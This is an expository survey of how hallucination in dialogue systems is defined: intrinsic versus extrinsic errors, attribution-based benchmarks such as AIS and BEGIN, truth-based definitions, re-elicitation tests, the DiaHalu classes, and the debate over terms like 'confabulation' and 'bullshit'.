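# Hallucination in dialogue systems: how it is defined and where it arises

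## What does it mean for a dialogue system to hallucinate?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, such as a customer-service chatbot, a booking assistant or ChatGPT. Most new ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Their replies are fluent but occasionally unfounded. The system may credit a novel to someone who never wrote it, or contradict what it told the user two messages earlier. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) defined it as "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they considered the most inclusive and standard definition.

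That wording suits a summary, which has one source document. In a conversation, several things could count as the source, or there may be no source. How the model generates text determines which of them can influence a reply, and how strongly.

### How a language model produces a reply

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Token *i* is drawn from P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*.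 "Charles" is likely to receive a high probability, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end.

In a conversation, the starting text consists of a system prompt, which is an instruction the user normally does not see, followed by all the messages so far, including the user's latest question. In the message format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, special markers record who produced each message, and the whole conversation becomes a single sequence of tokens ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn (OpenAI, 2025). The model continues from there. If it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a weather service, the application adds the result as another message and runs the model again.

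The dialogue history is everything said in the conversation before the current reply. The knowledge snippet is the text or set of facts that the system receives as the basis for its next reply. Both reach the model as parts of one token sequence, and both affect the reply in the same way, by making some next tokens more probable and others less. The sequence has a maximum length. According to the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), the ChatGPT application cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are gone.

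No step in the generation loop checks the sentence against a record of facts. Suppose a user asks who wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, and the model gives "Roald" a probability of 0.95 and "J." a probability of 0.01. About one reply in a hundred will then begin with "J.", and "K. Rowling" may well be the most probable continuation. Developers can make such draws rarer by lowering the temperature setting, which shifts probability towards the most likely words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four candidate words, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95. But if the top word is wrong, a lower temperature makes the error more consistent.

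Training does not add a truth check either. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and its penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Predicting a false sentence in the training text therefore lowers the penalty just as predicting a true one does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the statements in this text carry no "true/false" labels. Later stages train the model on good answers to instructions and on people's preferences between pairs of replies. These stages can favour true answers, and a model can learn to admit that it does not know. They do so by changing the probabilities, without changing the loop that turns them into words.

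Many current assistants generate reasoning before they answer, and many can search the web. Both can help a great deal. A search result, for example, may put the right name into the sequence just before the model has to generate it. However, the model produces its reasoning through the same token-by-token loop as its answer, and a retrieved page makes the right answer more probable but does not guarantee it.

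### Four kinds of dialogue system

Open-domain chat systems aim to hold an engaging conversation on any subject, often over many turns. The simplest ones have no factual source, so their replies go wrong mainly by contradicting what was said earlier in the conversation. Ji and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "What is your name?" and "May I ask your name?" with two different names. Some systems also receive a persona, a few lines such as "I like to ski", which their replies should not contradict.

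In knowledge-grounded dialogue, each turn comes with a knowledge snippet that the reply should be based on. The snippet may be a passage of encyclopedia text, or it may come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. One triple might link *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* to Roald Dahl by the relation "author". The survey includes a tennis conversation in which the reply doesn't match the snippet. The snippet lists Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray, but the system replies that it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. Researchers began to discuss hallucination in open-domain conversation more once datasets of this kind gave them something to check replies against.

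Task-oriented systems book tables, recommend hotels and handle support requests. In the classic design, one module interprets the request, a dialogue manager then decides what information to convey, and a generator puts it into a sentence. If the manager's output lists the Pickwick Hotel's price range as moderate and the generated sentence says it is high, the mistake is clear. If the sentence adds that the hotel is in San Diego, nobody can tell from the manager's output whether that is right. Tolerance for either is low because people act on what they read. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's support chatbot wrongly stated that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying the ticket.

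General assistants such as ChatGPT do the work of all three. A user may chat about a childhood book, ask a question with no document attached, upload a contract and ask about clause nine, then have the assistant book a train. The material a reply should agree with changes from turn to turn, and often nobody has specified which source should take priority when two conflict.

### What a reply can be checked against

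A claim in a reply can agree or disagree with the supplied material, the dialogue history, and the world, and it can agree with one while contradicting another. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the input text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but contradicts the text. The reverse also happens, when a system faithfully repeats an error in the supplied material.

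Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from factuality. A reply is faithful if it agrees with the material the system was given, whether or not that material is true, and factual if it agrees with real-world facts. Some researchers treat the source text itself as "the fact", which makes the two terms mean the same thing, but the Google example shows why it is useful to keep them apart.

Failures of faithfulness divide in two:

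- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the knowledge snippet or the dialogue history.
- An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the snippet and the history neither support nor contradict.

To apply these definitions, a reader breaks the reply into separate claims and checks whether the snippet or the history supports each one, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, since an extrinsic hallucination can be false or true. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a false example, the invented claim that Paris has the largest rainforest in Europe. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), the true statement that a Nubian goat is a British domestic breed is extrinsic because the source contains no information about goat breeds.

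Other authors define these terms differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reserve "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, so a true remark about goats would not qualify. Their definition of "intrinsic" is close to the usual one and covers contradictions of the user's prompt. For example, when they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the prompt has only one D.

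### One question, six replies

Suppose a user asks the system about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The only information in the knowledge snippet is that the book is a 1964 fantasy novel by Roald Dahl. Here are six possible replies.

| Reply | Do the snippet and history support it? | Is it true? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Roald Dahl wrote it." | Yes | Yes | Faithful and factual |
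| (b) "J. K. Rowling wrote it." | No, the snippet contradicts it | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| (c) "Dahl was born in Wales." | They leave it open | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination |
| (d) "I loved it as a child." | They leave it open | Not literally, since a program has no childhood | Extrinsic by the letter of the definition |
| (e) "Sounds good." | It makes no factual claim | It makes no factual claim | Irrelevant reply |
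| (f) "Chocolate is made from cocoa." | They leave it open | Yes | Extrinsic by the letter of the definition, and irrelevant |

Reply (b) is also an entity inconsistency, which means it names an entity (a particular person, place, work, organisation, date or other named thing) that conflicts with the snippet or the history. The reply is grammatical and answers the user, and the wrong name belongs to a real and famous author of children's fantasy, so a reader can spot the error only by checking the snippet or knowing the book.

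Replies (e) and (f) fail in a different way because they are irrelevant. An irrelevant reply does not respond to what was said, even if every statement in it is true. "Sounds good" would be a fine answer to a suggestion, but it does not fit here. The cocoa remark picks up a word from the book's title but is not about the book.

The definitions fit replies (c) and (d) less well. A person who mentioned Dahl's birthplace or recalled loving the book would just be making conversation. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a translation or a faithful summary should add nothing, while open-ended dialogue may tolerate or even require additions, as long as they are not false. Ji and colleagues also find more tolerance in dialogue, where a system has to be engaging as well as faithful. Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported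 statement such as (c) counts as a hallucination at all.

The labels also depend on the kind of system. If the same question came up in open-domain chat, without the snippet, nothing in the input would contradict reply (b). Both reply (b) and the correct reply (a) would then be extrinsic hallucinations under a literal reading of the definitions. There would be almost nothing to check faithfulness against, so choosing between Dahl and Rowling would require facts from outside the conversation. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar clash. A passage gives Sherlock Holmes's home as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might well call that a hallucination, while a researcher in general question answering might not.

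### Where the word came from

Computer vision researchers used "hallucination" before language researchers did, as a favourable term for adding plausible detail to sharpen a blurred image. The unfavourable sense entered language research through machine translation in the late 2010s, when Lee and colleagues found that a small change to an input sentence could produce a translation unrelated to it. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, placed such output at the extreme end of translation failures. They also studied hallucinations that occur with unaltered input, including translations detached from the source and translations stuck in a loop. These are rare, and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) suggests that the reason may be that translation is a closed task, which leaves a translator,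 human or machine, little room to add anything.

In summarisation, the word took on a milder and broader meaning. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, even if that part is correct. The problem is older than this use of the word. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work from 2017 in which models turned tables of data into fluent text that did not match the records.

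Dialogue researchers had long complained that chatbots contradicted themselves, but they usually called this "inconsistency". Around 2021 they adopted terms from summarisation research. *Neural Path Hunter* (2021) adapted Maynez and colleagues' two categories to conversations based on a knowledge graph. It counted a whole reply as a hallucination if any piece of information came from outside the relevant part of the graph, even if the rest was faithful. In July of the same year, Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 with a warning that it was prone to hallucinate, and explained the word as "confident statements that are not true". Meta thus defined hallucination by the truth, whereas *Neural Path Hunter* had defined it by the supplied facts.

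ChatGPT's release in November 2022 introduced the word "hallucination" to the general public. Brunello (2026) observes in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that the word soon covered a range of different failures, depending largely on who used it. Some scientists dislike it because it suggests a mind with disordered senses, and prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication". Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that the error has little in common with human perception. In popular use, it usually refers to false statements. OpenAI now defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", a definition that doesn't mention a source text.

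## Must a reply be false, or only unsupported, to count as a hallucination?

"Dahl was born in Wales" is true, so it is not a hallucination under OpenAI's definition. It is a hallucination under the definition that dialogue researchers took from summarisation, because the snippet does not mention Dahl's birthplace. That definition suits a company that runs a support chatbot on its own policy documents and wants every statement to come from them. OpenAI's definition suits someone who asks a general assistant about a novelist and mostly wants the right answer. Hallucination rates reported under the two definitions measure different things.

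### Support from an identified source

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most carefully specified definition based on support, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Any reader can apply its central test, which is to put "according to the source" in front of a statement and see whether the result is right. Formally, a statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

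Replies in a conversation rarely make sense alone, so the test applies to a reply's explicature, a paraphrase that carries its full meaning without the conversation. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". No passage can support that sentence on its own, because it doesn't specify who "he" is or when he was 25. The explicature is that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports this, although it never states his age.

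A reply can thus be supported by simple inference from its source. It is less clear how much background knowledge a reader may rely on when judging support. For example, a source might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can add these up to 558 minutes, but needs to know that the three films make up the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy to accept that total as the trilogy's length.

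Rashkin and colleagues had annotators first read the reply and the dialogue history without the source, and decide whether they could interpret the reply. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported all the information in the reply. Hiding the source at first stopped them from using it to make sense of an unclear reply. One unsupported detail, misleading wording or missing context was enough to fail the whole reply. The results of the two stages need to be read together, because the second alone can make a poor system look good. With one small model, annotators could interpret only 43% of the replies, but they judged 82.6% of those attributable to the source.

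Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition and treat source quality as a separate measurement. If the snippet wrongly credited *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* to J. K. Rowling, the reply "J. K. Rowling wrote it" would be fully attributable. Leaving truth out is sensible if the aim is to find out whether the generator or the document caused the error, but the user still gets the wrong author.

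Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) adapted AIS to knowledge-grounded dialogue in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, which introduced a benchmark called BEGIN. They trained four models on each of three collections of conversations and generated about 12,000 replies. Three annotators then put each reply into one of three categories:

- Fully attributable: the snippet supports all the information in the reply (23.5% of replies).
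- Not fully attributable: the snippet does not support at least some of the information, whether or not it is true (70.1%).
- Generic: the reply is vague enough to fit many conversations, such as "I don't know about that" (6.4%).

One snippet in BEGIN states that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and that *Pokémon* has more than 750 episodes. A system replied that Starr created *Pokémon* and Carlin directed it. The reply is not fully attributable, even though its names come from the snippet.

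The same category includes contradictions and off-topic replies. Dziri and colleagues tried to separate these from merely unsupported statements in a pilot study, but found the boundaries hard to define and annotate. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is therefore harder to apply to real replies than to textbook examples. An encyclopedia passage also cannot support a reply such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic", so Dziri and colleagues added the generic category so that a metric would not penalise such replies as heavily as an invented fact.

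BEGIN's standard is strict. Dziri and colleagues cite analyses in which more than 60% of the human-written replies in the same collections could not be attributed to the snippet, so the 70% figure partly reflects how people chat. The figure also counts a true remark about Dahl's birthplace alongside the *Pokémon* credits, so it is a poor estimate of how often a user would be misled.

### Agreement with the world or with the training data

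Large language models often answer questions that come with no document, so surveys of their errors needed a definition that covered these answers. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe two such surveys from 2023 in *HalluLens*. Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into factuality errors, which contradict or invent facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which are inconsistent with the user's instructions, the context or the reply's own logic. Zhang and colleagues listed conflicts with the input, with the context and with facts. In both schemes, an error about the world can be a hallucination even if nothing in the conversation contradicts it.

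Bang and colleagues think this confuses two problems. They define hallucination relative to the model's training data or input, and treat factual error separately. In one of their examples, a user asks a model with training data up to September 2023 about the most recent Summer Olympics, and the model answers Tokyo, 2021. By late 2024 this was wrong, because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games. They do not call it a hallucination, since the answer agrees with the training data.

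Bang and colleagues also give the opposite case. A document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris". This is true, but they class it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In another example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Under most definitions, this answer is a hallucination because it is false and nothing in the training data or the input supports it.

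*HalluLens* keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. The intrinsic category includes some statements that the input neither supports nor contradicts.

Hallucination is worth separating from factual error partly because the two have different remedies. A model that learns to decline questions beyond its knowledge will hallucinate less without knowing anything more. Retrieval can supply the missing facts. A single score for both problems would not show which one had improved.

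The definition's weakness is that it depends on training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Bang and colleagues assume that the data includes Wikipedia, write test questions from Wikipedia pages, and use invented names to ask about things that no training data could contain. They also accept any statement that some part of the training data supports, so a popular myth that the model picked up from a website would not count as a hallucination. The definition helps a developer find out whether the model or its data caused an error, but it is much less useful to someone who acts on the myth.

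Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 detection methods under both kinds of standard in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Each method estimates a model's uncertainty, and they checked whether high uncertainty went with hallucination. For one dataset, human annotators had marked every passage that conflicted with the supplied text or lacked support in it, so a true statement could count as a hallucination. Three other tasks came from *HalluLens*. Across three fairly small models, the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially between settings. The tasks also differ in format and length, so the definition is only one possible cause. Still, a detection method that works under one definition needs to be tested again under another.

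### Choosing a reference world

Liu and colleagues, who posed the question about Sherlock Holmes's address, argue that all these definitions have the same structure. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that the user can observe in the output. To apply the definition, an evaluator has to specify three things:

- The reference world, which determines what counts as true. It can be a document, a database, the current state of a web page or the facts of the real world.
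- The view, which is the part of that world available to the model.
- The conflict policy, which determines which source prevails when sources disagree.

The evaluator then breaks the reply *y* into a set of claims, C(*y*). A truth function T labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown, given the input *x*. The reply contains a hallucination if T(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in C(*y*).

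Different choices of reference world reproduce the older definitions. When a model summarizes a company's earnings report, the report is the reference world and nothing from outside may override it. If the report states that the company missed expectations, a summary stating that it exceeded them is a hallucination. When a question comes with no document, the reference world is the real one. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong because Jon Fosse won it. Liu and colleagues extend the same rule to a program that operates a web browser. If the program tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", it has hallucinated the button.

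Because the snippet wrongly credits Rowling, the conflict policy determines whether a reply that repeats the claim is a hallucination. "J. K. Rowling wrote it" is true in the reference world if the snippet prevails over outside knowledge, but it is a hallucination if real-world facts prevail. Liu and colleagues accept that the choice of policy can be subjective and ask evaluators to state it openly.

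Unsupported claims are harder to fit into this definition, because it counts only false claims. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model names a capital and adds that the population is two million. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false but the population as unknown. An extrinsic statement therefore doesn't count as a hallucination unless the evaluator declares the source complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. That assumption reproduces the strict definition from summarisation. It is odd for a one-sentence snippet on a novel, because it makes the true statement "Dahl was born in Wales" count as false.

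Liu and colleagues also want to exclude errors that do not come from a wrong picture of the world, such as when a model has usable signs of its own uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded confident answers. Their formal definition cannot exclude this case because it depends only on the claims in the output, and a rewarded guess can produce the same false sentence as a mistaken belief.

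Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination mainly by the incentive to guess. Liu and colleagues reply that expressing uncertainty does not correct a wrong representation of the world. For example, a browsing program that fails to detect a real "Submit" button may avoid hallucinating by reporting that it is unsure how to continue, but it still can't complete the payment.

### Confident error

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as an incorrect response that does not explicitly express uncertainty. The wrong answer "J. K. Rowling wrote it" is more dangerous than "I'm not sure, but maybe J. K. Rowling", which is also wrong but warns the reader to check. Kim and colleagues don't accept plausible wording as a sufficient criterion, because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent.

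They then divide errors according to whether the model can produce the right answer when someone asks differently. The comparison is with a well-known trick question: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The re-elicitation test looks for the same pattern in a model:

1. Ask the original question and compare the reply with the known right answer. If it is correct, the test ends.
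2. If it is not, ask again with paraphrases that add no hints, with different instructions, and with different sampling settings such as temperature. Do not retrain the model or give it new information.
3. If any of these attempts produces the right answer, label the case a semantic illusion. The model can produce the fact but did not do so the first time.
4. If no attempt produces the right answer but at least one reply, including the original, expresses uncertainty, label the case expressed uncertainty. It is not a hallucination.
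5. If every reply is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, label the case a confabulation. The fact is probably missing from the model or out of reach.

Kim and colleagues ran the test on factual questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used up to 30 paraphrases per question and found that about ten were enough for stable labels. More attempts can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper bound on the number of facts the model can't reach.

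The labels separate errors that behave differently. Kim and colleagues evaluated seven published methods that rely on uncertainty estimates. Of the errors they flagged, the methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions but only 3.9% of the confabulations. The methods also gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not regard as hallucination. The averages were 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions.

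However, each label describes a question put to a particular model, and it may not fit the reply that a user received. Suppose the model first replies with a confident "J. K. Rowling wrote it", then answers "I don't know" to one paraphrase and never gives the correct answer, Dahl. The label is then "expressed uncertainty", although the user saw none. Conversely, an original "I don't know" is labelled a "semantic illusion" if a paraphrase brings out the correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that admitting ignorance is not hallucinating.

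When Kim and colleagues added one instruction inviting the model to admit uncertainty, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the errors, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Reports of rates under this definition therefore need to include the test instructions.

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 35% defined hallucination as confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, regardless of confidence, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as inconsistency within a response. They then surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on such papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

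The survey is small, and an author can separate hallucination from uncertainty without accepting the rest of Kim and colleagues' definition. Sorting the papers also required judgement. The audit places Bang and colleagues' *HalluLens* among those that count any factual error as hallucination, although the paper explicitly rejects that view.

There is some evidence that confidence matters to users as well. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) object that the usual taxonomies classify the text and leave out its effect on the reader, so an error that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as one that the user acts on. They asked 193 people to rate replies from language models on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for verifiable sources and 0.09 for presentation that does not deceive. These users found more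 fault with sourcing and presentation than with accuracy, although their ratings are impressions from sessions meant to provoke hallucinations.

### The same replies under each definition

The table applies the definitions to four of the replies about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The first four columns of replies use the same correct snippet as before. In the last column, the snippet wrongly credits Rowling and the system repeats the error.

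| Definition | (a) "Roald Dahl wrote it." | (b) "J. K. Rowling wrote it." | (c) "Dahl was born in Wales." | (d) "I loved it as a child." | Reply (b) with a false snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS (Rashkin and colleagues) | Attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable | Attributable |
| BEGIN (Dziri and colleagues) | Fully attributable | Not fully attributable | Not fully attributable | Generic or not fully attributable | Fully attributable |
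| Plausible but false statement (OpenAI) | No hallucination | Hallucination | No hallucination | Hallucination only if taken literally | Hallucination |
| *HalluLens* (Bang and colleagues) | No hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination | Hallucination only if the reply had to rest on the snippet | Unclear | Factual error, no hallucination |
| Liu and colleagues, snippet complete and final | No hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | No hallucination |
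| Liu and colleagues, real-world facts final | No hallucination | Hallucination | No hallucination | Hallucination only if taken literally | Hallucination |
| Kim and colleagues | No hallucination | Hallucination, unless the test yields expressed uncertainty | No hallucination | No known right answer to test against | As for (b), if Dahl is the accepted answer |

Replies (a) and (b) are fairly easy to classify, because the tests of support and truth give the same result. The tests disagree on reply (c) and the false snippet. Definitions based on support count the true remark about Wales as a hallucination but accept the false statement about Rowling when the snippet contains it. Definitions based on truth give the opposite results. *HalluLens* falls between the two, because it accepts both the input and the training data as sources.

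Reply (d) raises a different problem because small talk may not make a claim at all. Rashkin and colleagues designed AIS for statements about the external world, and a fond memory may not count as one. A BEGIN annotator might well call the reply generic, since it would suit almost any children's book. The re-elicitation test has no right answer to compare the reply with.

An evaluator who records separately whether a reply is supported and whether it is true can recover most of the rows in the table. An evaluator who records only a yes or no for "hallucination" loses that information and has to go back to the replies to get it.

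### The dispute over the word

Some critics would give up the word "hallucination". Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that lying and hallucinating both involve some concern with the truth, which language models lack. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead others about this lack of concern, and soft bullshit otherwise. In their view, ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

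The three philosophers put the case to a wider audience in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, a normally reliable sense has failed, but they argue that a chatbot never tries to represent the world. They add that calling its errors hallucinations encourages people to treat the program as a mind and may shift blame away from its programmers and users.

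By their own account, a model is bullshitting even when its statements are true. The term therefore applies equally to "Roald Dahl wrote it" and "J. K. Rowling wrote it", so it cannot replace a label meant to distinguish them. They also see little reason to think that the model's outputs connect to any internal representation, but this view is open to challenge. Kim and colleagues found that, of the uncertainty signals, those from inside the model were the most useful for detecting confabulations. This suggests that true and false answers can differ inside the model, though it doesn't prove that the model has any concern for truth.

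Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the "bullshit" account has implausible implications. Routledge also presents evidence that such language undermines efforts in education to reduce harm from these tools.

"Confabulation" is a popular alternative to "hallucination". In medicine, it means unknowingly filling a gap in memory with a false recollection. According to *Confabulation* (2024), its supporters like it because it implies neither sensory experience nor malice, though it still compares models to the human mind. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) describes it as more apt than "hallucination" but objects that both words suggest a malfunction. That objection has some force, because a model produces true and false sentences through the same token-by-token process.

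Other researchers favour "fabrication". Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred it, but the word can suggest deliberate deception, a suggestion that supporters of "confabulation" want to avoid. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025), proposes "data-driven fabrication" or "model confabulation". Marwala objects that "hallucination" obscures causes such as poor training data and borrows from human psychology, although "model confabulation" borrows from human psychology too.

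Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" alike. They argue that a metaphor fails if the two things it compares are too different, if people can't match their parts, or if the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear, as in "life is hell". They ask what anyone would lose by no longer describing factual mistakes in mental terms. We would probably lose very little for plain errors such as the Rowling reply. But "factual mistake" does not cover a true statement that the snippet doesn't support, and research on knowledge-grounded dialogue needs a name for that too.

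The reasons for keeping the term "hallucination" are mostly practical. Liu and colleagues consider it too entrenched to replace and would prefer that researchers state what they mean by it. Kim and colleagues keep it as the general term because "confabulation" has a narrower clinical meaning, an error caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge. A model that answers a question with Rowling, then with Dahl when the question is slightly rephrased, has made a different kind of error from confabulation in that sense.

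## Do contradictions, irrelevant replies and nonsense count as hallucinations?

If a system answers a question about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* with "Sounds good", it makes no factual claim, so most definitions of hallucination don't cover the reply. Some dialogue researchers still count such replies as hallucinations, along with replies that contradict what the system said earlier.

### DiaHalu and its five classes

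*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of annotated conversations built on this broad view. To collect errors that models make in the normal course of a conversation, Chen and colleagues had two copies of the same model (either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) talk to each other, and gave each copy a system prompt with a topic. The conversations covered factual questions, tasks such as asking about bus times, chit-chat between two personas, and school mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues call the factual conversations "knowledge-grounded", but supplied no knowledge snippets with them, so these conversations mainly test what the model learned in training.

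In the factual and task-oriented conversations, one copy played the user. The researchers rewrote its messages when they didn't sound like a person, had the models continue from there, and annotated only the other copy's replies. They did not edit the chit-chat and mathematics conversations this way.

This produced about 4,000 conversations, and they kept 1,103, with about seven rounds each. They threw out badly formatted conversations and removed near-duplicates to balance the numbers with and without hallucinations. The main result, that 43% of the conversations contain a hallucination, therefore depends partly on which conversations they kept.

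The annotators were researchers in linguistics and language processing. They first labelled about 50 conversations of each kind, discussed their disagreements with outside experts and refined the definitions. They then labelled the rest and settled differences by vote. Their agreement was 0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They calculated it at the end of the process, so the discussions may have raised it. They used five classes:

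- **Non-factual:** the reply conflicts with facts about the world. A user asks whether bears usually sit on chairs, and the system answers that this is their habit.
- **Incoherence:** the reply conflicts with the input, the context or itself. The system says that the 101 bus doesn't run on Saturdays, then that it runs every day of the week.
- **Irrelevance:** the reply brings up something unrelated to the conversation. One speaker mentions a father who works at a police station, and the other answers that being a qualified teacher also requires skills.
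- **Overreliance:** the model trusts the context too much and responds seriously to something false or unanswerable. Earlier in the same chat, the first speaker had joked that the father was a policeman and so worked in a barber shop. The other replied that being a policeman in a barber shop requires skills.
- **Reasoning error:** any error in a mathematics conversation. The model divides 16.043 by 4.211 and gets 3.5, when the answer is about 3.81.

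The table shows how often hallucinations occurred in each kind of conversation, and how they divided among the classes.

| | Factual | Task-oriented | Chit-chat | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 371 | 210 | 263 | 259 |
| Conversations with a hallucination | 46.4% | 35.7% | 37.6% | 50.2% |
| Share that were non-factual | 64.3% | 35.5% | 28.6% | – |
| Share that were incoherent | 16.5% | 38.2% | 32.4% | – |
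| Share that were irrelevant | 11.5% | 18.4% | 29.5% | – |
| Share that were overreliance | 7.7% | 7.9% | 9.5% | – |
| Share that were reasoning errors | – | – | – | 97.7% |

An annotator who looked only for non-factual replies would have missed about seven in ten of the hallucinations in chit-chat, which is the best argument in these data for the broad view. A casual conversation between two personas contains few facts to get wrong, and the replies fail in other ways.

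The classes are not neatly defined. Whether a mistake counts as a "reasoning error" depends on the kind of conversation, and a wrong quotient would presumably be classed as non-factual anywhere else. Incoherence is very broad. The annotation guide extends it to "factual and relevant nonsense", to replies that don't suit the context, and to contradictions between the two speakers when both are making statements. Read literally, that last rule makes it incoherent for the model to flatly disagree with someone who claims that a policeman works in a barber shop, even though playing along would count as overreliance.

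### Conflicts with the input, the context and the facts

*Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey that first appeared in 2023 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler scheme that sorts hallucinations into three types by what they conflict with. An input-conflicting hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied, as when a model summarises a text about a friend called Hill and calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination conflicts with what the model has already generated. In the survey's example, a user asks about the commissioner of the NBA, the North American basketball league. The model correctly names Adam Silver, but a few sentences later it is discussing Stern, his predecessor. A fact-conflicting hallucination conflicts with established knowledge, as when a model names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal.

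Zhang and colleagues use "conflict" loosely in their survey. They gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned. They call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, but nothing in their description contradicts the answer. The usual term would be extrinsic hallucination. They also class all unverifiable statements as fact-conflicting, though they admit that other researchers disagree.

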